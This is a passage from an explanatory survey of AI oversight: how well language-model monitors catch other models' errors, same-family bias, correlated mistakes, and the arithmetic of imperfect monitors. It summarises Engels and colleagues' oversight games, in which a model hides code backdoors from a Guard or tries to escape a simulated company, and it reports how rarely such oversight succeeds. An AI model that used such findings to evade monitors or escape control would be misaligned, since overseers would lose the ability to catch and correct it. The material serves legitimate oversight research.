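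Zhou and colleagues think that accuracy levels off on hard problems because none of the monitors could solve them reliably. They had a language model read the monitors' explanations, and it found a mistake in the monitor's own answer in 39.1% of the wrong rejections on hard problems. On easy problems, nearly every strong monitor can find the answer, so its success depends on noticing subtle mistakes in another model's argument, which its pass rate doesn't measure.

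The levelling off is not a permanent limit, because "hard" here means hard for 15 models from 2024 and 2025. A newer model that solves most of these problems might be a much better monitor on them. Something like this happened in Yeadon and colleagues' physics study, where Fable 5 was a far better monitor than Qwen3-32B.

Those results combine errors from weak and strong solvers. Zhou and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-7B as monitors of one weak, one medium and one strong solver. Both monitors caught a smaller share of errors as the solver improved, and GPT-4o's lead shrank. On reasoning in ordinary language, both caught fewer than half of the strong solver's errors, and Qwen2.5-7B caught more than GPT-4o. GPT-4o kept a slight overall advantage only because it accepted more of the correct solutions.

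In mathematics, discarding the solutions that either monitor rejected improved the strong solver's accuracy by at most about 10 percentage points. Part of the reason is that a solver that is already right 90% of the time has only 10 points left to gain. But the falling detection rates also matter, and a count added in the current version of Zhou and colleagues' paper helps explain them. A language model looked for surface-level errors, such as self-contradictions, in the solvers' work and found fewer as solvers became more capable. If the obvious signs of error disappear, a somewhat better monitor can catch few additional errors.

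A larger monitor may also help mostly by raising fewer false alarms. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks. Within each family, larger monitors consistently rejected fewer correct solutions, but the share of wrong solutions they accepted did not fall consistently and often rose. Overall accuracy still went up, so an operator who looked only at accuracy could choose a larger monitor and get a lower detection rate.

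Zhou and colleagues describe a simple test of whether a larger monitor is worth its price. The operator collects about eight solutions per problem from the solver, half of them wrong where possible, and has both candidate monitors judge them. If the monitors have similar balanced accuracy, the smaller one is the better choice. In a trial with GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o added little on the hardest problems or on a separate set of equally hard ones. It was clearly more accurate on somewhat easier problems, where it was worth using. The researchers guessed that GPT-4o uses 100 billion parameters at a time, in which case each word it writes would take about 14 times as much computation as a word from Qwen2.5-7B. The test shows only which monitor is better value for money, and on the hardest problems neither may be good enough.

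### Checking relatives and strangers

Lu and colleagues compared how well models check their own solutions, solutions from other models in their family, and solutions from other families. Their main comparisons used 21 monitors from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek families. They scored each pairing by verifier gain, which is the accuracy of the solutions a monitor accepts minus the solver's accuracy without a monitor. Gains were smallest when models checked their own solutions and largest when they checked solutions from other families.

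Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves and from models in their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. One possible reason is that some recent models already check their work while solving. If a model misses an error during that check, it will probably miss it again when verifying the solution. Lu and colleagues searched solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "that's wrong", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

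However, the averages may exaggerate the effect of family. Qwen3 models were among the best solvers, so a Qwen3 monitor checks strong solvers within its own family and many weak ones in other families. Weak solvers' errors are easier to catch regardless of family.

*Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of medical questions about images, addresses this problem for models that check their own answers. Its statistical analysis controls for how lenient each monitor is, how readily monitors accept each solver's errors, and which dataset the question came from. The monitors were not told which model had written each answer, but every monitor was still more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of other models.

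Lu and colleagues tested whether resemblance matters beyond family names by converting solutions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measuring how close the solver's and monitor's lists were. Across 108 pairings of models from different families, monitors accepted more wrong solutions from solvers whose work resembled their own, and the gains were smaller. This pattern may partly reflect the models' strength, because two accurate models will often write similar solutions just because both are right. In a second test, the researchers compared the probability each monitor assigned to a solver's text with the probabilities other monitors assigned to the same text. This removes differences between solvers, and monitors still missed more errors when the resemblance was greater.

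Training in reasoning widened the gap between how well models check their own family's solutions and how well they check those of other families. Lu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models before and after the training that follows pretraining. This training raised the models' problem-solving accuracy by an average of 8.2 percentage points for Qwen2.5 and 35.4 for Qwen3. The trained models accepted more of their own wrong solutions but became more useful for checking other families. A strong reasoning model is therefore a poor choice to check its own solutions, even if it would be a good monitor for a model from another family.

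Models with different family names can also have a common origin. The DeepSeek models in this study are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on solutions by its larger R1 model, but Lu and colleagues count them as a separate family from Qwen2.5. An operator who pairs models by developer could unknowingly pair two that share an origin.

Checking with the same model can still be worthwhile. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists several advantages that a checker can have over an identical solver. The checker can compare several attempts and investigate where they disagree, focus on one claim at a time, look up a source the solver missed, or follow a checklist based on past failures. Each of these gives the checker different information or a narrower task, which partly compensates for sharing the solver's weaknesses.

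The type of task matters too. Lu and colleagues found the largest gains on Sudoku, logic puzzles, school arithmetic and competition mathematics. Solving one of the logic puzzles means finding true and false values that satisfy every clause of a formula. That may take a search, but checking a proposed answer only requires substituting the values into each clause. Checking a matrix multiplication saves much less work, since the straightforward check is to do the multiplication again. (A faster randomized check exists, but it saves little on the 4 × 4 matrices in the study.) Gains were also smaller on questions of science, social science and everyday knowledge, where a monitor needs much the same facts as the solver.

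### Measuring whether two models make the same mistakes

Two models can write differently and still get the same things wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a more direct measure of shared mistakes called CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement. Accurate models agree often just because both are right, so CAPA compares their observed agreement with what independent models of the same accuracy would show:

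CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

If the models have accuracies a and b on multiple-choice questions with k options, then

expected agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) / (k − 1).

The term ab is the chance that both models are right. The other term is the chance that both pick the same wrong option, assuming that each model's errors are spread evenly across the wrong options. CAPA is 0 when the models agree as often as independent models would, negative when they agree less often than that, and 1 when they always agree.

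Suppose a solver answers 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly, a monitor answers 70 correctly, and both are right on 62. The monitor alone is right on 8, the solver alone on 18, and both are wrong on 12. Expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 / 3 = 0.58. If the monitor accepts only solutions that match its own answer, the table shows how much its results depend on the 12 questions both get wrong.

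| | Same wrong answer on all 12 | Different wrong answers on all 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| CAPA | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| Detection rate | 8 / 20 = 40% | 20 / 20 = 100% |
| False alarm rate | 18 / 80 = 22.5% | 18 / 80 = 22.5% |

The monitor is equally accurate in both columns, but it catches all of the solver's errors in one and fewer than half in the other. An older measure, error consistency, depends only on whether each model was right, so it is 0.32 in both cases. Monitors that follow the solver's argument instead of comparing answers won't behave exactly like this, but the example shows why a monitor's accuracy alone doesn't predict its detection rate.

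The full version of CAPA uses the probability each model gives to every option, not just its final choice. If a solver gives two options 60% and 40%, and a monitor gives them 70% and 30%, their agreement on that question is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. The formula for expected agreement uses the average probability each model gives to the correct option in place of its accuracy.

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether judges favour models that make similar mistakes. Nine models judged free-text answers by 39 models without reference answers. The researchers calculated CAPA from multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Every judge gave higher scores to models more like itself. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice questions (51% against 41%).

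After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. The scores combine the right and wrong answers that a judge accepted, so they are not detection rates. But the correlation suggests that excluding the solver's own family from the possible monitors is not enough to prevent favouritism.

### Why changing families may help less as models improve

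Goel and colleagues then compared 130 models from a public leaderboard. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and calculated each model's average CAPA with other developers' models in the same group. More capable models made more similar mistakes. This trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and question difficulty did not seem to explain much of the trend.

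Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same tendency. They examined 71 models on 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. They also estimated how much a shared developer contributes to this agreement:

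| | 71 models on four-option questions | 349 open models, mostly on ten-option questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement when both are wrong | 60% | 42% |
| Agreement from random choices | 33% | 13% |
| Effect of sharing a developer | +2 points | +7 points |
| Effect of both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average | +14 points | +5 points |

In the smaller set of models, accuracy mattered much more than having the same developer. In the larger set, having the same developer mattered slightly more than accuracy, and sharing a base architecture added another 8 points. Choosing a monitor from a different family therefore helps, but much of that benefit can disappear when both the solver and the monitor are highly capable. Models from different developers can also make the same errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of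 the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

Both measures of agreement assume that independent models would choose evenly among the wrong options. One wrong option is often more tempting than the others, so even unrelated models will agree more than this assumption predicts. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) instead estimates each pair's expected agreement from the answers of other models, which is a better way to find out whether two models are unusually alike. But it makes little difference to an operator whether the solver and monitor share a mistake because of their training or because the question is misleading, since the monitor will probably miss it either way.

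Evidence from outside multiple-choice tests is mixed. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because an event nobody could have foreseen makes every forecast wrong in the same direction. Tan and colleagues found more encouraging results on short factual questions without answer options, where other models shared relatively few of Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors. Open-ended questions allow more ways to be wrong, so models may share fewer errors on them.

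Lu and colleagues' finding that stronger models are better monitors for other families seems to conflict with these results, but it averages over solvers of all strengths, including models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. A strong monitor can be very useful for checking weak solvers and still share many mistakes with another strong model. Choosing a monitor is therefore difficult when the solver is one of the best available. A much weaker monitor may make different mistakes but be unable to follow the solution, while a monitor strong enough to follow it is more likely to have the same misconceptions.

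Using two monitors is one possible compromise. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. A Claude review in a fresh session and a review by another developer's model together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh Claude reviews. Reviews by different models also overlapped less, with both catching 37–46% of the errors that at least one caught, compared with 52.2% for two Claude reviews.

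The improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than one from a different family, because the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews. Reviews by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest model in the test, were no better than Claude's own. The combined figures also leave out false alarms, which accumulate when two models review the same work. Song could not verify the records of the Claude reviews, and all the errors were injected, so the experiment gives only modest support for using a second family.

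### Overseers and opponents in four games

Engels and colleagues also tried to predict how well weaker models can oversee stronger ones in general. They designed games in which each model has one Elo rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini, the Guard's opponent. They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better reply.

They expected skill at a game to rise with general ability only in a middle range, with a plateau on either side. A model below that range is too weak to play properly, so a small improvement doesn't help, and a model above it already plays as well as the game allows. They tested this on a simple game where two players take turns adding 1 to 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who always leaves the total at 1, 6, 11 or 16 can't lose, so a model that has discovered this strategy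 gains nothing from more general ability. The results showed both plateaus, with some irregularities among weaker models.

The four main games were closer to real oversight. The table shows the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the Houdini's general ability is 400 points above the original Guard's.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Effect of greater ability | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
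| Mafia | Five villagers must identify a hidden enemy through discussion and votes | Both roles improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two arguing models is right | Guards improve, Houdinis do not | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malfunction in a program | Both roles improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Prevent an AI from escaping in a simulated company | Guards improve, Houdinis hardly change | 9.4% |

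Debate's 51.7% is by far the highest success rate of the four games, but it is hardly better than no oversight, because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time. In the other three games, the Guard's chances are no more than about one in seven. Engels and colleagues estimate that the chances fall further as the gap widens.

### Chains of supervisors

These estimates already assume the best use of nested scalable oversight, in which developers have a weak model oversee a slightly stronger one. If that succeeds, they trust the second model to oversee a third, and so on. Each step is easier than overseeing a much stronger model directly, but every step has to succeed.

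The calculation is simplest when skill in both roles rises one point for each point of general ability. Suppose that n steps divide a total gap of d points equally, and let c be the Houdini's advantage over a Guard of the same general ability. The chance that the whole chain succeeds is

[1 / (1 + 10^((c + d/n)/400))]ⁿ.

The table uses a gap of 800 points. At equal ability, the Guard has a 400-point advantage over the Houdini in one game (c = −400), and neither side has an advantage in the other (c = 0).

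| Number of steps | Success if the game favours the Guard | Success if neither side has an advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 27% | 0.03% |

When the game favours the Guard, dividing the gap into four steps raises the chance of success from 9% to 33%. With eight steps, the extra opportunities for failure outweigh the benefit of smaller gaps. When neither side has an advantage, a chain lowers the chance of success. A chain can therefore help only if the method already works well between equals.

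The best number of steps also depends on how quickly the two roles improve. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, where Guards improve faster, Engels and colleagues found that the best number of steps rose as the gap widened. In Backdoor Code, two steps were best over a limited range, after which a single step was better again.

### Whether the games predict error detection

The results for Backdoor Code suggest that the games are not a harder test than checking for honest mistakes, even though Houdinis try to avoid detection. Among backdoors that worked, those written by stronger models were no more likely to get past the Guard, but in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, stronger solvers' honest mistakes were harder to catch. The games may therefore miss the effect that makes large models' reasoning difficult to monitor.

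Elo ratings give a rough idea of the size of this effect. If catching an error counts as a win, a detection rate of p corresponds to a solver whose rating exceeds the monitor's by

D = 400 log₁₀((1 − p) / p).

Qwen2.5-72B catches 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's errors and 17% of Qwen3-32B's, which correspond to rating differences of −131 and +275 points. Switching the solver from Llama-3.1-8B to Qwen3-32B therefore has the same effect as adding about 406 points to the opponent's rating. In Debate and Wargames, the Houdini's rating barely changed with ability, so a forecast based on either game would be much too optimistic here. The 406-point figure is not typical, because it comes from one illustrative pair of solvers and the conversion ignores false alarms.

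A more basic problem is that Elo gives each player one rating for all opponents. A higher-rated monitor should therefore catch a larger share of every solver's errors than a lower-rated one. But in Zhou and colleagues' comparison of GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, the weaker monitor caught more of the strong solver's errors on ordinary-language reasoning. Elo also cannot represent a monitor that is good at checking most models but poor at checking itself, a pattern found in Lu and colleagues' results and in *Verification Mirage*.

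The formula for chains also assumes that the steps are independent, because it multiplies their chances of success. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependence between steps could make the real result better or worse. For example, a small model might review a medium-sized model's verdict on a large model's solution. If the small and medium-sized models share the misconception behind an error, the small one will probably approve the mistaken verdict, and the extra step will then give no protection.

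Approving a model's solutions also doesn't show that the model can supervise the next one. On the easiest problems in Zhou and colleagues' study, models that solved nearly everything still differed noticeably in how well they monitored. Before trusting any model in a chain, a developer would need to test it as a monitor on natural errors made by the model it will check.

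## Calculating what an imperfect monitor lets through

An operator can calculate how many errors will get through, and how far to trust an accepted solution, from the solver's accuracy a, the monitor's detection rate d, and its false alarm rate f. The detection rate alone is not enough, because both results also depend on how many errors the solver makes.

### The accuracy of accepted solutions

A share a of the solutions is correct, and the monitor accepts 1 − f of those. The remaining 1 − a are wrong, and the monitor accepts 1 − d of those. Therefore

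accepted accuracy = a(1 − f) / [a(1 − f) + (1 − a)(1 − d)].

The denominator is the share of all solutions that the monitor accepts. Verifier gain is the accepted accuracy minus a, which simplifies to

verifier gain = a(1 − a)(d − f) / (share accepted).

The gain is zero when d equals f, and it shrinks as the solver approaches 100% accuracy.

Before checking, the odds that a solution is correct are a / (1 − a). Among accepted solutions, the odds are higher by a factor of (1 − f) / (1 − d). Halving the share of errors missed doubles the odds, while cutting false alarms from 10% to zero raises them by only a ninth.

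### A weaker and a stronger solver

The table compares two solvers, A and B, over 100 solutions each.

| | Solver A | Solver B |
|---|---|---|
| Solver's accuracy (assumed) | 60% | 85% |
| Detection rate (measured) | 68% | 17% |
| False alarm rate (assumed) | 10% | 5% |
| Errors made | 40 | 15 |
| Errors accepted | 12.8 | 12.45 |
| Correct solutions accepted | 54 | 80.75 |
| Accuracy of accepted solutions | 80.8% | 86.6% |
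| Verifier gain | 20.8 points | 1.6 points |

Only the detection rates were measured. They come from Zhou and colleagues' test of Qwen2.5-72B on errors by Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B. The test used matched problems, so the rates could differ on each solver's ordinary work. The assumed false alarm rates are in line with the same study.

Replacing solver A with B reduces total errors by 25 but undetected errors by only 0.35. B is still the better solver, since the monitor accepts more of its solutions and a larger share of those are right.

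The fall in verifier gain from 20.8 to 1.6 points exaggerates how much worse the monitor performs on B. If its detection and false alarm rates were the same on B as on A, the gain would still fall to 9.1 points, and 4.8 errors would get through. More than half of the drop therefore occurs because B makes fewer errors. The number of errors accepted is a clearer guide to the risk.

Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in real pairings, where gains were largest for weak and medium solvers. On one set of mathematics problems, Gemma-2-9B was 10.3 percentage points less accurate than Gemma-2-27B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions, the difference was 2.5 points.

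A monitor can have a lower detection rate on a stronger model's work and still have a higher accepted accuracy, as tests of computer programs show. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) treated the limited tests in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, as the monitor and used more thorough tests to identify the wrong programs. The limited tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Yet *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found that programs that passed were more likely to be wrong if a weaker model had written them. Weak models write so many more wrong programs that more of them can pass, even when the tests catch a larger share.

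### Trying again after a rejection

A system can respond to a flag by asking the solver for another solution, and repeat this until the monitor accepts one. If S is the share of solutions accepted, Iyengar shows that the chance of ending up with a correct solution within N attempts at a problem is

accepted accuracy × [1 − (1 − S)ᴺ].

For solver A, this gives 54% after one attempt, 72% after two and 78% after three. More attempts cannot raise the figure above 80.8%, because each new wrong solution has the same chance of getting past the monitor.

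The figure for one attempt is below A's unaided accuracy of 60% because the monitor rejects six correct solutions in every 100 and the solver cannot replace them. Iyengar found a real example in software repair, where an AI agent fixed 32.5% of benchmark problems when it submitted its first attempt, but 25.1% when a monitor could reject that attempt.

Lu and colleagues tested whether verifier gain predicts the benefit of trying again, using 144 pairings of solver and monitor and up to ten attempts per problem. The predictions matched the actual improvements much better with ten attempts than with three, as expected, because the formula describes the limit as the number of attempts grows.

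That limit can still be too high when problems vary in difficulty. Suppose A's 60% is an average of 90% on easy problems and 30% on hard ones, with equal numbers of each. With the same monitor, repeated attempts can reach 96.2% on the easy problems but only 54.7% on the hard ones, an average of 75.4% instead of 80.8%. The 80.8% figure gives easy problems too much weight because the monitor accepts more solutions to them, whereas a system that keeps trying eventually submits one solution to every problem.

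### What a person reviewing only flagged work sees

Suppose a person reviews everything the monitor flags and nothing else. For every 100 solutions, the results are as follows.

| | Solver A | Solver B |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions flagged | 33.2 | 6.8 |
| Real errors among them | 27.2 (82%) | 2.55 (37.5%) |
| False alarms | 6 | 4.25 |
| Errors the reviewer never sees | 12.8 | 12.45 |

With solver A, the reviewer regularly sees real errors and has good reason to think checking is worthwhile. With B, the monitor misses five errors for every one it catches, but it raises few flags and most are false alarms, so the reviewer might reasonably conclude that B rarely makes mistakes and that the monitor is too strict.

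The flagged solutions can't correct this impression, because the reviewer would see the same 2.55 real errors and 4.25 false alarms if B were right 97.45% of the time and the monitor caught every error. To tell the two situations apart, someone has to check a random sample of the accepted solutions. About 13.4% of the solutions accepted from B are wrong, so a sample of 50 would contain six or seven errors on average, compared with none if the monitor caught every error.

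If the reviewer corrects every flagged error, A ends up with 87.2 correct solutions out of 100 and B with 87.55. B needs about 26 fewer reviews, so it is the more efficient choice even though its flags are less reliable.

### What a second monitor adds

The operator could add a second monitor and flag a solution whenever either monitor objects. Suppose each misses a share m of the errors. If ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

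m² + ρm(1 − m).

For solver B, m is 83%. If the monitors' misses are independent, 69% of the errors get past both. If they miss exactly the same errors, 83% get past both, and the second monitor catches no additional errors.

Real pairs fall in between, since capable models share many mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), models judged which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families that judged how pairs of sentences were logically related.

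| Correlation between misses | Share of errors both miss | Errors accepted per 100 of B's solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 69% | 10.3 |
| 0.07 | 70% | 10.5 |
| 0.39 | 74% | 11.2 |
| 0.56 | 77% | 11.5 |
| 1 (the same) | 83% | 12.45 |

The middle rows are only illustrations, because neither study measured how often monitors miss errors in reasoning. The row for 0.07 is probably too optimistic, since a small open model is likely to miss more than 83% of a strong solver's errors.

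Even in the best case, the second monitor catches only about two more errors per 100 solutions. If its false alarms are also independent of the first monitor's, the combined false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 9.75%, adding four false alarms. The accuracy of accepted solutions rises from 86.6% to 88.1%.

Adding more monitors runs into the same difficulty. Kohli calculated the number of independent votes that would carry as much information as n correlated ones:

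effective votes = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. Some of the 51 may be reasonable disagreements, because many items were ambiguous and the correct label was whatever most of 100 people had chosen.

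A majority vote makes accepted solutions less accurate when it raises the acceptance rate for wrong solutions by a larger factor than the rate for correct ones. Iyengar compared one verdict with a majority of nine, each from a judge picked at random from a pool of eight. On competition mathematics, acceptance of wrong answers rose from 50.7% to 53.4%, while acceptance of correct ones rose from 93.1% to 95.5%. The first increase is proportionally larger, and the extra verdicts were of no practical use. A third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so more verdicts mostly repeated the mistake. On graduate-level science questions, however, the majority accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers, and the system's final accuracy rose by up to 4.8 points.

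### How far a monitor can replace trusted labels

All these calculations need the solver's accuracy, which someone has to estimate from solutions with trusted labels. Experts are expensive, so the operator might have the monitor judge thousands of solutions and use experts only to correct the monitor's bias. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how many expert labels this could save.

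The method starts with the share of a large set of solutions that the monitor accepts. Experts label a small random sample, and the operator adds the average difference between their labels and the monitor's verdicts to that share. For solver B, the monitor accepts 93.2% of the solutions. If the experts' sample shows that 93.2% is 8.2 points too high, the corrected estimate is 85%. The correction removes the bias, but it is imprecise because it comes from a small sample. The operator can reduce the imprecision by giving the monitor's verdicts less weight when they are less informative.

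With the best weighting and unlimited verdicts from the monitor, each expert label is worth 1 / (1 − ρ²) expert labels used without the monitor, where ρ is now the correlation between the monitor's verdicts and the truth. Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² is at most one half if the monitor is right at least 50% of the time but no more often than the solver is. Each label is then worth at most two, so the monitor can at most halve the number of expert labels needed.

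The reason becomes clearer from the flags. A monitor that accepts everything is right exactly as often as the solver. Each error it catches improves on that record, and each false alarm worsens it. A monitor that is right no more often than the solver must therefore raise at least as many false alarms as it catches errors, so at most half of its flags are real. Let π be the share of flags that are real, g the share of solutions flagged, and e the solver's error rate. Then

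ρ² = [(π − e) / (1 − e)] × [(d − g) / (1 − g)].

The first factor is at most one half because π is at most one half. The second is at most 1 for any monitor whose flags are better than random. Requiring the monitor to be right at least half the time excludes monitors so bad that reversing their verdicts would be informative.

For solver B, the monitor's verdicts are right 83.3% of the time, slightly less often than B's answers, so the theorem applies. The saving is far below the limit. Each label used with the monitor gives as much precision as 1.03 labels without it, so the operator still needs 97 labels instead of 100. For solver A, the verdicts are right 81.2% of the time, well above A's 60%, so the theorem does not apply. Even so, each label gives only as much precision as 1.57 labels without the monitor, and the operator needs 64 instead of 100.

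The savings can be even smaller when the solver correctly answers every question that the monitor would. If each question has two possible answers, a monitor that compares the solver's answer with its own then never catches an error, because whenever the solver is wrong, the monitor has chosen the same wrong answer. Dorner and colleagues show that in this case each label is worth at most 1.125 labels used without the monitor.

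The theorem assumes that every solution is either right or wrong, that experts label a random sample, and that the estimate has no systematic bias. It also treats the judge as a black box, without modelling which questions it tends to get wrong. Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for judges that give a probability, but only for this estimation method.

Larger savings are possible when checking is much easier than solving, or when a strong monitor judges a much weaker solver. In the main experiments, which used multiple-choice questions and comparisons between chatbots, savings exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Sampling each subject separately can also avoid the limit if the monitor is better than the solver in some subjects, but this rarely helped in practice.

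The theorem concerns only the number of labels needed to measure a solver's average accuracy. It does not limit the verifier gain or the share of errors a monitor can catch, and a monitor that saves few labels may still be useful for filtering solutions.

### Setting an acceptable detection rate

The detection rate an operator needs depends on what mistakes cost. Take the value of one correct solution as 1, and let M be the cost of a missed error and F the cost of a false alarm. If a caught error costs nothing, the average value per solution is

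a(1 − fF) − (1 − a)(1 − d)M.

This leads to two different requirements. For the monitor to be better than no monitor, the errors it catches must save more than its false alarms cost:

d > afF / [(1 − a)M].

For the solver and monitor together to be worth using at all, the average value must be above zero:

d > 1 − a(1 − fF) / [(1 − a)M].

Suppose that a missed error causes a loss of 8 and that the operator discards flagged solutions, so a false alarm causes a loss of 1, the value of the discarded solution.

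| | Solver A | Solver B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate needed to improve on no monitor | 1.9% | 3.5% |
| Detection rate needed for the system to be worth using | 83.1% | 32.7% |
| Actual detection rate | 68% | 17% |
| Value of 100 solutions without the monitor | −260 | −35 |
| Value of 100 solutions with the monitor | −48.4 | −18.9 |

The monitor reduces the losses from both solvers, but neither system is worth using. An operator who asked only whether the monitor helped would miss this. If the loss from a missed error were 4 instead of 8, solver B would be worth using even without a monitor. If it were 100, the monitor would need to catch 94.6% of B's errors for B to be worth using.

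Stroebl and colleagues ran a similar calculation on real programs, setting the penalty for a wrong program that passed its tests at 0 to 8 times the benefit of a correct one. When the penalty was above zero, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free. For some weak models and high penalties, it was zero. Problems that take many attempts tend to be hard, and a program that finally passes on a hard problem is more likely to be wrong.

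If the monitor reports a probability of error, the same costs imply that flagging a solution is worthwhile when that probability is above F / (F + M), which is 1/9, or about 11%, in this example. This works only if the monitor's probabilities are accurate, and the operator needs to check them again when the solver changes. Iyengar tested 19 scoring models on wrong mathematics answers by Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B. With a fixed threshold, 16 of them passed the larger model's wrong answers more often than the smaller model's. When Iyengar adjusted the threshold for each solver so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did so, about what chance would produce. Stronger solvers may therefore seem harder to check partly because the threshold has become too lenient, although this test covered only one pair of solvers.

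False alarms can do more harm than wasting reviewers' time. On its alignment blog, OpenAI explains that people stop using a tool that is too slow or raises too many false alarms, so for its code-review agent it accepted a somewhat lower detection rate in return for more reliable flags. That can be the right decision even when missed errors are serious, because errors go uncorrected if people ignore the monitor's flags.

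The operator should compare the required rate with the low end of the measured range rather than the best estimate. For example, if a monitor catches 40 of 100 errors in a test, the margin of error is about 10 points, so its true catch rate could be about 30%, below the 32.7% required for solver B.

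## Helping a smaller monitor see more

A monitor that falls short of the required detection rate may do better with more specific instructions, a solution that is easier to follow, objections from another model, a reading of the solver's internal activity, a mechanical check, or the votes of other monitors. So far, only objections from another model have clearly helped monitors catch recent strong solvers' own mistakes, and they did not help the smallest monitors.

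### Telling the monitor what to look for

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content Safety*, wrote a prompt that lists nine kinds of faulty reasoning in three groups:

- Reading the problem: misinterpreting the question, dropping a condition, or translating words into the wrong symbols.
- Doing the work: invalid logic, miscalculation, or contradiction.
- Managing the work: going round in a loop, drifting away from the question, or jumping to a conclusion without the steps to support it.

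Each time the solver finishes a step, the monitor receives the problem and every step so far. It outputs whether the new step is wrong, which of the nine kinds of error the step contains, how confident it is, a quote of the faulty words, and an explanation of the fault. If it finds an error, the system stops the solver. To limit false alarms, the prompt instructs the monitor to judge only the newest step and to ignore guesses such as "Maybe X is true".

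The researchers tested four monitors on 450 flawed solutions, with and without the list. They counted a success only when the monitor identified the first false step. The table shows one average for the six kinds of error in reading and working, and another for the three kinds in managing the work.

| Monitor | Reading and working, no list | Reading and working, with list | Managing, no list | Managing, with list |
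|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.0% | 60.3% | 78.0% | 85.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 76.3% | 78.0% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 78.7% | 79.0% | 43.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.0% | 83.3% | 25.3% | 94.7% |

Gemini 3 Flash's overall score rose from 63% to 87%, but nearly all of the gain was on errors in managing the work. Those errors mostly came from attacks designed to derail or stall a model, and made up at most 1.7% of natural errors on Omni-MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems. The list is therefore useful against attacks but helps very little with natural errors.

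Dropped conditions remained the hardest kind of error to locate. With the list, the monitors found between 34% and 50% of them, and only GPT-4o had improved much, from 18% to 34%. Park and colleagues got a far larger gain on omissions by defining them in the prompt, so how much such definitions help seems to depend on the monitor and the task. The natural errors in this test came from older Qwen and Llama models, so the results are weak evidence about today's strongest solvers.

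A narrower instruction can help much more. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) asked nine models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, whether an assistant's reply had leaked another customer's data. In the easiest cases, the leaked value was obviously the wrong kind, such as a blood type given as a delivery address. A 20-line program got all of these cases right, but the models' balanced accuracy averaged only 60.9%. More capable models were not detectably better, although with nine models only a strong relationship would have been detectable. Xu then added one sentence asking whether the value was the right kind for the field. Among the seven models tested both ways, average balanced accuracy rose from 58.9% to 83.8%.

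Xu compares each monitor with the best result that its input allows:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV.

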